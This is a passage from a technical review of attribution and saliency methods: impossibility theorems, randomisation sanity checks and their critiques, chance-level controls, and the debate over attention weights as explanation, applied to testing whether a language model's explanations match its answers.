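This classification fits the pattern on COMPAS, where the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed with Integrated Gradients. The first two methods both add noise to the input, and the other two both scale it.

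Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the maximum error, over all inputs, of the best linear approximation to the model. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least $d$. This is because every linear function has an error of at least $d$ at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood containing that input.

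The earlier example of the gradient's blind spot, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ at $x = 2$, illustrates this. The gradient corresponds to a flat line at height 1, which is exact from 1 to 2 but wrong by 1 at 0. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline corresponds to a line of slope ½, which is exact at 0 and 2 but wrong by ½ at 1. No straight line has an error below ¼ everywhere between 0 and 2, so neither method can be best for every purpose.

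Han and colleagues therefore argue that it is futile to ask for the best map without naming a neighbourhood. Once the user names one, the best linear explanation is whichever minimises the loss there. They also propose a minimum requirement called model recovery, which a method meets if some setting of the noise lets it reproduce a linear model exactly. The theorem does not rule this out, since $d$ is zero for a linear model. But language models are far from linear, so meeting the requirement is weak evidence about maps of a language model. The framework also leaves out some popular methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT.

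### Correlated features and retrained models

Rankings can also change when the method stays the same and someone retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They define the three terms as follows:

- **Faithful:** the ranking places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attribution scores do. This takes the scores as given, so it is a weaker demand than faithfulness to how the model reached its output.
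- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce, for example with different random seeds.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair of features, without ties. It has nothing to do with scores that add up to the output.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, meaning that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, one model scores $j$ above $k$ and another scores $k$ above $j$. Suppose that a ranking is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it must put one of the two features first, say $j$. Because it is stable, it must also put $j$ first for the second model. But that model scores $k$ higher, so a faithful ranking must put $k$ first, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a proof checker.

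The Rashomon property is easy to satisfy when two features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping their roles in a trained model gives a second model with the same expected accuracy but with their attribution scores swapped. In gradient boosting, where each decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, the first tree may use one of the two features rather than the other by chance. The model then gets most of their shared information from that feature, which therefore gets the higher score.

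For two features with correlation $\rho$, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between their scores. At $\rho = 0.9$ the formula gives 5.3, but in their experiments the trees used one feature only about 2 times as often as the other with one-split trees, and 1.3 times as often with trees of depth three. They therefore treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude guide. In random forests, which train their trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

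In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had feature rankings that changed when the model was retrained. Averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 separately trained models cuts the rate of ranking reversals below 1%, but the resulting ranking is incomplete because truly interchangeable features tie.

Caraker and colleagues' theorem compares several models under one method, so it does not explain why LIME and Integrated Gradients disagree about a single trained model. It limits how far a finding about one model generalises to retrained copies. If an answer and its explanation both depend on "friends" in one trained model, one or both might depend on "people" in a retrained copy. Bilodeau and colleagues have proved a separate impossibility result about what some methods can reveal about a fixed model.

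The effects of changing the method and changing the model can also interact. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image classifiers to recognise lung diseases in chest X-rays. They used two methods related to Grad-CAM to compare each network's maps before and after fine-tuning. The comparison covered the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. They measured stability mainly by the intersection over union of the highlighted regions, and also reported the correlation between the full maps.

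| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network by overlap under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a "complete architectural reversal", but only the top two networks swap places, and ResNet50V2 is last under both methods. Their correlation figures are a stronger reason for caution, because ResNet50V2 is the most stable network by correlation under both methods. They recommend that anyone who claims stability either test several attribution methods or restrict the claim to the one used. These results suggest that the claim should also name the similarity measure.

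### Wrong maps or different questions?

When two maps of one output conflict, sometimes at least one is wrong, as with LIME's sampling noise or the incomplete Integrated Gradients scores for OLMoE. A map can also be computed correctly but misread. In the example above, input times gradient gave $X_3$ a score of 4.5, which is the correct product but twice what the feature adds to the output, so a user who reads it as a share of the output will be wrong.

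When exact calculations disagree, numerical error cannot be the cause. Much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues observed resembles these cases. Their maps had largely converged, and agreement on COMPAS varied with the type of neighbourhood, as it would if the methods were measuring different things. Sarpong and Commey take this view, arguing that disagreement "reflects the choices, not the model" except to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution.

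For a linear model, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value give identical maps if they use the same baseline. If they disagree despite sharing a baseline, the model must be nonlinear somewhere between the baseline and the input. For example, occlusion and Integrated Gradients disagree about the product $x_1x_2$ because of a property of the model, namely that neither feature has any effect without the other.

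Attribution methods can disagree because they measure different things, and a map that correctly measures one of them may still be useless. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero embeddings passes through inputs that match no real text, where training has placed little constraint on the model's behaviour. The resulting map may be exact but reveal little about how the model handles ordinary sentences. An investigator who explained every disagreement this way would also excuse genuine mistakes, and so needs a way to tell mistakes from differences in what the methods measure.

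Sarpong and Commey recommend holding the choices constant when comparing maps. Put into practice, their rule gives a sequence of checks:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same target and score the same features.
2. Rerun each method with more samples or steps, and check the sum of the scores if the method is meant to be complete. A map that keeps changing, or a sum that misses its total, indicates numerical error.
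3. Run both methods on a linear function for which their definitions predict the same map. A difference there points to a mistake in the code or its settings.
4. Give both methods the same baseline and the same treatment of absent features, then compare the maps again. If they now match, the original conflict came from those settings.
5. Attribute any remaining gap to the methods' definitions, and decide which definition fits the claim.

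For the function $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline disagrees with the Shapley value with a baseline of (1, 0), but the two methods agree if both use either one of these baselines. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), they disagree even when both use a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients raises both features from zero in proportion, so $x_1$ is always the smaller one and gets all the credit. The Shapley value adds the features one at a time, and the output stays at zero until both are present, so they share the credit. Integrated Gradients therefore suits claims about which feature limited the output, while the Shapley value suits claims about which features had to be present.

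## Could two maps agree for reasons unrelated to what the model learned?

An edge detector is an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. If we used these edges as an attribution map, every output of every model would have the same map for a given image, so the maps for any answer and any explanation would agree perfectly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced what a model had learned with something random and checked whether its maps changed. They found that some popular attribution methods come close to behaving like an edge detector.

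### Randomising weights and labels

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so a map that explains a trained network should change when the weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they randomised the layers one after another, from the output back to the input, and computed a new map after each step. In a layer-by-layer version, they randomised a single layer and left the others as trained. They used Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion MNIST).

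They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If shuffling the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans left the maps unchanged, the maps could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

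They measured similarity in four ways: Spearman's correlation of the signed scores, Spearman's correlation of the absolute scores, the structural similarity index (SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch), and a measure that compares the directions of edges in each region. Real maps compared with random noise scored within 0.005 of zero on all four.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
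|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes |
| Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients | signs change, outline of the object remains | signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | almost no change | some change, but the map still highlights the digit |

Many networks use ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient by setting every negative value to zero as it passes back through a ReLU. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the method therefore cannot identify features that counted against the output. Adebayo and colleagues also applied it to a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, and the maps for trained and random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

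For input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the similarity measure. Spearman's correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. By the other three measures, the maps from before and after randomization still resembled each other, because the image is a factor in both. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of gradients, the image's structure dominated the product, especially in mostly blank images such as MNIST digits.

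The methods that changed least also produced maps that looked most like the output of an edge detector. A network with one layer shows how a map can mark edges without any learning. The network slides a 3-by-3 filter over the image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient for pixel $p$ is

$$\sum_{q \in N(p)} r_q\, w_{qp},$$

where $N(p)$ is the 3-by-3 block of positions around $p$, $r_q$ is 1 if the ReLU at position $q$ is active and 0 if it is not, and $w_{qp}$ is the filter weight that links pixel $p$ to that ReLU. In an even area, such as a clear sky, the ReLUs around every pixel form the same pattern, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. This is true of random filters as well as learned ones.

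### Why some methods ignore the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same failure in a whole family of methods that replace the gradient with other rules for passing credit back through a network. Several versions of LRP belong to it. One common rule divides the credit of unit $i$ among the units $j$ in the layer below, in proportion to their positive contributions:

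$$Z_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\, w_{ij}h_j)}{\sum_k \max(0,\, w_{ik}h_k)},$$

where $h_j$ is the activity of unit $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $i$. Passing credit from the output to the input means multiplying by one such matrix for each layer, and none of the matrices has a negative entry.

In an invented example, every layer has two units. Each unit passes two thirds of its credit to the matching unit in the layer below and one third to the other unit in that layer. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the credit on the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

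| Layers passed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 1.00 |

If one of the two cross-links had a negative sign, the maps would stay at right angles through any number of layers. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices turns every starting point into a multiple of the same map. The layers nearest the output then lose their influence on the map, even though they determine which class the network predicts.

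The researchers confirmed this on 200 ImageNet images by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. Methods with this problem gave almost identical maps, with an SSIM very close to 1, while other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. DeepLIFT was the only modified rule they tested that avoided the problem, because it lets positive and negative credit influence each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT had the problem too. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and SHAP do not have it.

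Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the 2018 study's code that kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. The 2018 results therefore understate how much these maps change, but the maps are still insensitive to later layers. Sarpong and Commey count modified backpropagation rules among the hidden choices that make a method fail randomization checks. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead interprets these maps as showing what input information the network used, not as scoring the inputs.

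The same mathematics may also matter for generated text. Walker and Ewetz produce their traced maps by multiplying repeatedly by a matrix whose negative scores they have set to zero, so the traced maps of different outputs could become more alike over a long chain of reasoning.

### Objections to the tests

Critics accept that a map should depend on the model but dispute what a failed test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task distorts the results. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may well do the same. The two maps can therefore match even if the attribution method is sound.

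They therefore designed tasks in which a correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, a network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit, and another learned to identify the shape. In a third, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, the guided backpropagation and gradient maps differed clearly from those of a random network. In the second and third tasks, both methods highlighted the relevant object.

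This shows that guided backpropagation is sensitive to training in some settings. It doesn't refute the finding about later layers. Yona and Greenfeld designed the tasks so that the early layers of a trained network would differ from those of a random one, so a method that ignored the last layers could still pass. Their evidence is also mostly example images.

How much attribution maps change when a model's weights are randomised depends on the model as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) scored this change for four methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5 and the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1. This is partly because EfficientDet-D0 has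 no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation reduces to the plain gradient there. On Faster R-CNN, the methods based on guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern unrelated to the photograph, which raised the SSIM between maps from the trained and random networks. The scores rest on visual judgements of 15 detections.

### Noise can pass the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that randomisation tests and deletion tests rank methods in conflicting orders. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the network's score for the class fell. The score fell further when the regions were chosen using guided backpropagation or several versions of LRP than when they were chosen using the gradient, input times gradient or Integrated Gradients. But guided backpropagation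 did worse than those last three methods in the randomisation test.

Both results can be true. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, so a map that outlines the object will find important pixels even if it would look the same for any other class. But Binder and colleagues also identified faults in the randomisation test itself. One is the similarity measure. For a patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM is

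$$m \cdot \frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)},$$

where $m$ compares the average scores of the two patches and $c$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the fraction is close to zero. Low similarity counts as success, so a method that returned random numbers would score almost perfectly.

Real methods can benefit in the same way. Suppose the true maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.8. If an attribution method adds independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the true scores, the measured correlation drops to 0.4. The method looks more sensitive to the model only because it is less accurate. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which helps explain why gradient-based methods did so well in 2018.

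Randomising from the output downwards causes another problem, because it leaves the early layers as they were. If those layers do not respond to a patch of water behind a fish, nothing built on top of them can respond to it either, and a correct map will continue to give the water a low score. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Take two groups of units of equal size, one at least ten times as active as the other, and suppose that the stronger group pushes a unit in the next layer upwards. Under random weights, the probability that the weaker group pushes it up even more is at most

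$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arctan(10)}{\pi}\approx 0.03 .$$

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should then remain similar too. They conclude that researchers should use the test only to detect whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

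Preprocessing can also decide whether a method passes a randomisation test. Binder and colleagues cite work showing that Integrated Gradients passes cascading randomisation with signed scores but seems to fail with absolute ones. The same contrast appeared in the 2018 study's Spearman correlations.

### Repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two modifications. The "smooth" test averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing it, and it randomises from the input upwards. The "efficient" test randomises the whole network at once and avoids similarity measures. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and computes the entropy

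$$\xi = -\sum_{b} p_b \log p_b ,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of scores in bin $b$. The result is the relative increase in $\xi$ after randomisation. If three quarters of the scores lie in one bin and a quarter in another, the entropy is 0.56. If randomisation spreads them evenly over four bins, it rises to 1.39, an increase of 147%.

Smoothing worsened the results of the gradient-based methods most. Their maps resembled the random network's maps more than the original test had suggested, while the result for guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains part of the 2018 ranking but not most of it. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad in the efficient test.

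Hedström and colleagues also included a control that assigned scores at random. It scored lower under the efficient test than under the original one, as it should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below the random control. They also rated each test from 0 to 1 on how reliably it behaves when the inputs or the model are disturbed. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the efficient one between 0.55 and 0.74. The efficient test scored higher in 12 of 16 settings, often by less than the margin of error.

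The maps from every method tested changed at least somewhat when the weights were random, so all the methods pass the yes-or-no version of the test. Passing is therefore a necessary but very weak condition. Random numbers pass, and so would a method that tracked some part of the network that has no effect on the output.

### The tests on text

Most of this evidence concerns images, and the results for text are different. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared Inception with BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They computed Integrated Gradients with and without its multiplier, the difference between the input and the baseline. On images, dropping the multiplier nearly halved the SSIM between maps from the trained and randomised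 networks. On text, the median cosine similarity was close to zero with or without the multiplier.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain the contrast by how token scores arise. An embedding's coordinates have no visible structure like the outline of a bird, and positive and negative scores cancel when the researchers add them up across a token's coordinates. Some studies of language models add up absolute values instead, so nothing cancels and tokens with large embeddings can dominate every map. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise computing maps with and without the multiplier. Their text results come from only one classifier and about ten examples, so the advice is worth following for language models too.

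### Random networks as a standard of comparison

Researchers now use random networks to check other kinds of findings about models' internals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with nontrivial accuracy, although the model had learned nothing.

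The paper argues that researchers should compare a finding with the result of the same analysis on a randomised network, because random networks can far exceed chance. It also suggests milder alternatives, such as randomising one block of layers or using a checkpoint from early in training. The right baseline depends on the claim. A fully random network shows what the architecture and input produce together, while comparing with an early checkpoint shows what later training added.

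A second example is sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into features that ideally each have one meaning. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), high scores on automated tests of meaning do not show that these features reflect learned computation. In *SAEBench* (2025), features from a trained language model scored only slightly higher on such a test than features from a random one. Probing the model's activity directly gave 94% accuracy with the trained model and 84% with the random one, so training accounts for 10 percentage points, which the 94% figure alone would not show. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares the technique with random baselines.

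### The same problem when comparing two outputs

Cross-output agreement compares maps of two outputs from one model, and high similarity counts in the model's favour. An attribution method that ignores most of the model will therefore make any model look self-consistent. The LRP maps that hardly differed between classes, for example, would show very high agreement between an answer and almost any other output. Such a method will fail a randomisation test, which compares maps of one output from two models, because high similarity there counts against the method.

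Noise has the opposite effect. It makes a method look sensitive in the randomisation test, but hides agreement that really exists between two outputs.

A method that responds to the model can still inflate agreement if both maps contain the same factor. Suppose an answer has the gradient (1, 3, 0) with respect to three features, and its explanation has the gradient (1, 0, 3). The answer depends most on the second feature and the explanation on the third. Suppose also that the input is (10, 1, 1).

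| | Gradient | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | (1, 3, 0) | (10, 3, 0) |
| Explanation | (1, 0, 3) | (10, 0, 3) |
| Cosine | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Spearman's correlation | −1 | 0.5 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |

For a linear model, the second column is correct because the first feature contributes 10 to both outputs. But the agreement comes mainly from the size of that feature, which is the same for every output the model could produce, so we can infer little from it about whether the model learned to use the same evidence for both.

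The result also depends on whether the scores are signed. If the gradients were random, the large first feature would push the cosine of signed maps close to 1 about half the time and close to −1 otherwise, so the average over many examples would be near zero. With absolute scores, the cosine would usually be high. Averaging the cosine over many pairs of signed maps therefore gives some protection against a shared factor, while a single pair gives none. That protection disappears if the large feature tends to raise the probability of both outputs. In a prompt, the marker at the start or the list of answer choices could be such a feature.

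### Chance levels

For top-*k* overlap, the chance level is easy to calculate. If an input has $d$ tokens and the two rankings are unrelated, each of the first map's top $k$ tokens has a probability of $k/d$ of being in the other map's top $k$. The expected overlap is therefore

$$\frac{k}{d}.$$

With $k = 5$, the top tokens of two unrelated maps overlap by 25% on average for a 20-token question and 5% for a 100-token passage. An average overlap of 30% would therefore be close to chance for the question but well above it for the passage. Overlap also varies a lot between examples, and unrelated maps of a 20-token question share at least three of their top five tokens about 7% of the time.

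If two maps over $d$ tokens are unrelated, their Spearman correlation averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d-1}$. For 20 tokens that is 0.23, so a correlation of 0.2 in one example could easily be chance, but an average of 0.2 over thousands of examples is very unlikely to be. The chance level of cosine similarity depends on whether the maps contain negative scores, as the flat maps of T5 showed.

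These figures assume that every token is equally likely to rank high. In real prompts, "hamburger" will probably outrank "a" in the map of almost any output. The maps of two unrelated outputs will then agree more often than the formulas predict, so the baseline level of agreement has to be measured.

### Four controls

An investigator can test for this by replacing the model's weights with random ones and computing new maps of the original answer and explanation. A random model would write gibberish, so it should score the existing text instead of producing its own. If agreement stays high, it must come from the input, the architecture or the attribution method. Low agreement is less informative because a random model's maps may be mostly noise. An early checkpoint, or the base version of a chat model, makes a harder comparison.

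For the hamburger question, the investigator can compare the map of the answer "have fun" with the map of an explanation for a different answer, "indigestion", keeping the prompt, the model and the style of the text the same. If the wrong explanation agrees with the answer as well as the right one does, the agreement is not specific to the answer, and the comparison cannot tell the two explanations apart. The right explanation may still be faithful, since faithful explanations of both answers may depend on "eating" and "friends".

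The investigator can keep the hamburger question in the prompt but map **an unrelated text**, such as the model's explanation for a question about sailing. Any agreement with the answer's map reflects patterns common to all outputs, such as high scores for the start marker or for the last words of the prompt. The unrelated text should be about as long as the real explanation. It will also be much less probable given the prompt, which may affect the map, so this agreement is only an approximate floor.

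Computing the map of the same output twice with the same method gives a ceiling on agreement, because maps of two different outputs can hardly agree better than two maps of the same output. With LIME or sampled Shapley values, each run needs a fresh random sample, since reusing one sample for the answer and the explanation can give both maps the same errors and raise their agreement. For a method without randomness, such as Integrated Gradients, the investigator can change the number of integration steps to check for numerical error.

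If the errors in the two maps are independent, classical test theory gives the highest correlation to expect:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_A\, r_E},$$

where $r_A$ is the correlation between repeated maps of the answer and $r_E$ the same for the explanation. In an invented set of results, $r_A$ is 0.7 and $r_E$ is 0.5, which gives a ceiling of 0.59.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Answer and its own explanation | 0.42 |
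| The same texts, randomised model | 0.05 |
| Answer and unrelated text | 0.20 |
| Answer and explanation of "indigestion" | 0.38 |
| Ceiling from repeat runs | 0.59 |

The score of 0.42 is high compared with the randomised model's, but the explanation of the wrong answer reaches 0.38, so most of the agreement comes from both texts being about the same question. If we rescale the scores so that the explanation of the wrong answer is 0 and the ceiling is 1, the explanation of the right answer scores (0.42 − 0.38) / (0.59 − 0.38), or about 0.19.

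Published studies have used some of these controls, often for other purposes. Adebayo and colleagues used randomised models to judge attribution methods. Sixt and colleagues compared maps with those for a random class, which is the different-answer control applied to images. Even for methods that responded to the class, this comparison gave an SSIM of 0.4 to 0.8, so the floor can be well above zero. Müller and colleagues did repeat runs, applying LIME ten times to each article. Parcalabescu and Frank's repeated CC-SHAP runs are similar, but they mix changes in the explanations with noise in the maps. Ambsdorf used an explanation module that received only text, which served a purpose similar to a randomised model because its explanations should have been unfaithful.

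Wiegreffe and colleagues' masking check of the gradient does not show how well the maps of two unrelated outputs would agree. The similarity scores quoted earlier for T5, CC-SHAP and the PSCB are raw values, with none of these floors subtracted. The 8B Llama model's average of 0.417 under LIG could be strong evidence of self-consistency if an unrelated text scored 0.1, but almost no evidence if it scored 0.4.

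## Is the claim stronger when several attribution methods agree?

If an answer and its explanation have similar attribution maps, an investigator can repeat the comparison with a second attribution method. Most practitioners studied in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* routinely ran several methods on one prediction. The second method adds less evidence the more likely it is to make the same mistakes as the first. The longest-running debate about agreement between methods concerns attention weights.

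### The debate over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance. They mainly studied a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions before weighting its positions. For each text, they ranked the words by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they removed the word. Across their datasets, the average Kendall's tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and the gradient, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and word removal.

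Small differences among unimportant words could have lowered these figures. But that noise should also have lowered the correlation between the gradient and word removal, which was more than 0.2 higher on average. In a simpler network that encodes each word separately, attention and the gradient agreed much better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.84. In a BiLSTM, each position carries information from the whole text, so a high weight on a position doesn't necessarily mean that the word there mattered. Jain and Wallace conceded that the gradient and word removal are not the ground truth, and that nobody can say exactly how strong the correlation should be.

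"Attention is not Explanation" also gives the example of a negative film review in which the model's attention was on the word "waste". Moving the attention to "was" did not change the prediction, so the paper argues that the two words cannot both be responsible for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, called the correlation experiments "convincing" but rejected the second argument because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, after training, and had cut the weights off from the part of the network that computes them. No trained model had therefore produced those maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced attention with equal weights for every word. On the 20 Newsgroups dataset, this lowered F1 (an accuracy score) only from 0.942 to 0.934. The lowest correlations with the gradient came from the same dataset, so they may show only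 that the model did not need attention there.

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention correlates well with feature importance, and tested whether attention maps increased people's trust in a model and their reliance on it. They still concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation. Trust is different from faithfulness, but their result is a reason not to treat agreement with other methods as enough to qualify attention as an explanation.

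### Do the other methods agree with each other?

Jain and Wallace's test assumes that established methods agree well enough to serve as a standard. Neely, Schouten and colleagues checked this in *Order in the Court* (2021), using LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, as well as attention. They applied the methods to a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on two datasets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb) and three of sentence or question pairs (MNLI, SNLI and Quora). They trained three copies of each model and computed maps for 500 examples per dataset. The table shows Kendall's tau averaged over the five datasets.

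| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The first two rows compare a method with its own variant, since Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT. Neely and colleagues left both pairs out of their averages, which were 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Attention's average agreement with the five methods was 0.18 for the BiLSTM and 0.17 for DistilBERT, so on DistilBERT attention agreed with the other methods slightly more than they agreed with each other.

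Neely and colleagues reject the idea that agreement between attribution methods measures their quality. If it did, at most one of the five methods could be close to correct on DistilBERT. A ranking of words captures only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. For instance, when two words together make one sentence contradict another, it is unclear which should rank higher. Unless researchers know the correct ranking, a rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

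Agreement between attribution maps can be informative. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, and people call both "SHAP", but their maps often differ. This does not mean either method is wrong, but users cannot treat them as interchangeable.

In their follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) give a reason for caution about the measure. All but one of the methods highlight the word "technically" in a film-review sentence, yet the average tau for that sentence is 0.01. They advise practitioners to try several methods and let people judge which maps fit human intuition. That advice is hard to accept for claims about honesty, because fit with intuition shows only plausibility. The diagnostic tests they recommended in 2021 suit such claims better.

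In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) defend the use of agreement and attribute much of the disagreement between methods to measuring it with Kendall's tau. They assume that a trained model has only one true ranking of features for each decision, so if two maps conflict, at least one is unfaithful. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is a counterexample, because it has different maps that are each exact.

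| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Method B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Both methods give nearly all the credit to "great", yet Kendall's tau between their maps is −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which is the cosine of two maps after subtracting each map's mean, is 0.99. Jukić and colleagues therefore prefer Pearson's correlation, but it can hide disagreement about the less important words. Here the 0.99 is due to "great", and the correlation among the other six words is −1.

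Pearson's correlation was also higher on their real data, but the two measures use different scales. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of $r$ corresponds to

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r .$$

For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on a BiLSTM that separated subjective from objective sentences, the reported tau was 0.43 and the Pearson correlation was 0.64. The formula converts a Pearson correlation of 0.64 to a tau of 0.44, so the two measures show about the same agreement. On IMDb, the tau of 0.28 is well below the 0.41 that the formula predicts, so unimportant words may have lowered it there. For DistilBERT, the same two methods had Pearson correlations of only 0.20 to 0.27, so they disagree even when Pearson correlation, the better measure, is used.

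### When a second method adds evidence

Two methods can support the same verdict even if their maps of one output look different, because each compares the answer with the explanation using its own scores. Suppose that a method reports agreement with probability 0.8 if the two outputs do rely on the same input, and with probability 0.4 if they do not. Suppose also that shared reliance was as likely as not beforehand. After one method reports agreement, its probability is

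$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.4} \approx 67\% .$$

If a second, independent method also reports agreement, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.4^2} = 80\% .$$

Two methods are "independent" here if, once we know whether reliance is shared, one method's result doesn't help us predict the other's. If the second method always repeats the first one's result, the probability stays at 67%. The next table includes some cases between independence and full repetition.

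| What the investigator finds | Probability of shared reliance |
|---|---|
| One method reports agreement | 67% |
| Two independent methods both report it | 80% |
| Both report it, but the second copies the first half of the time | 72% |
| Both report it, but the second always copies the first | 67% |
| One of two independent methods reports it and the other does not | 40% |
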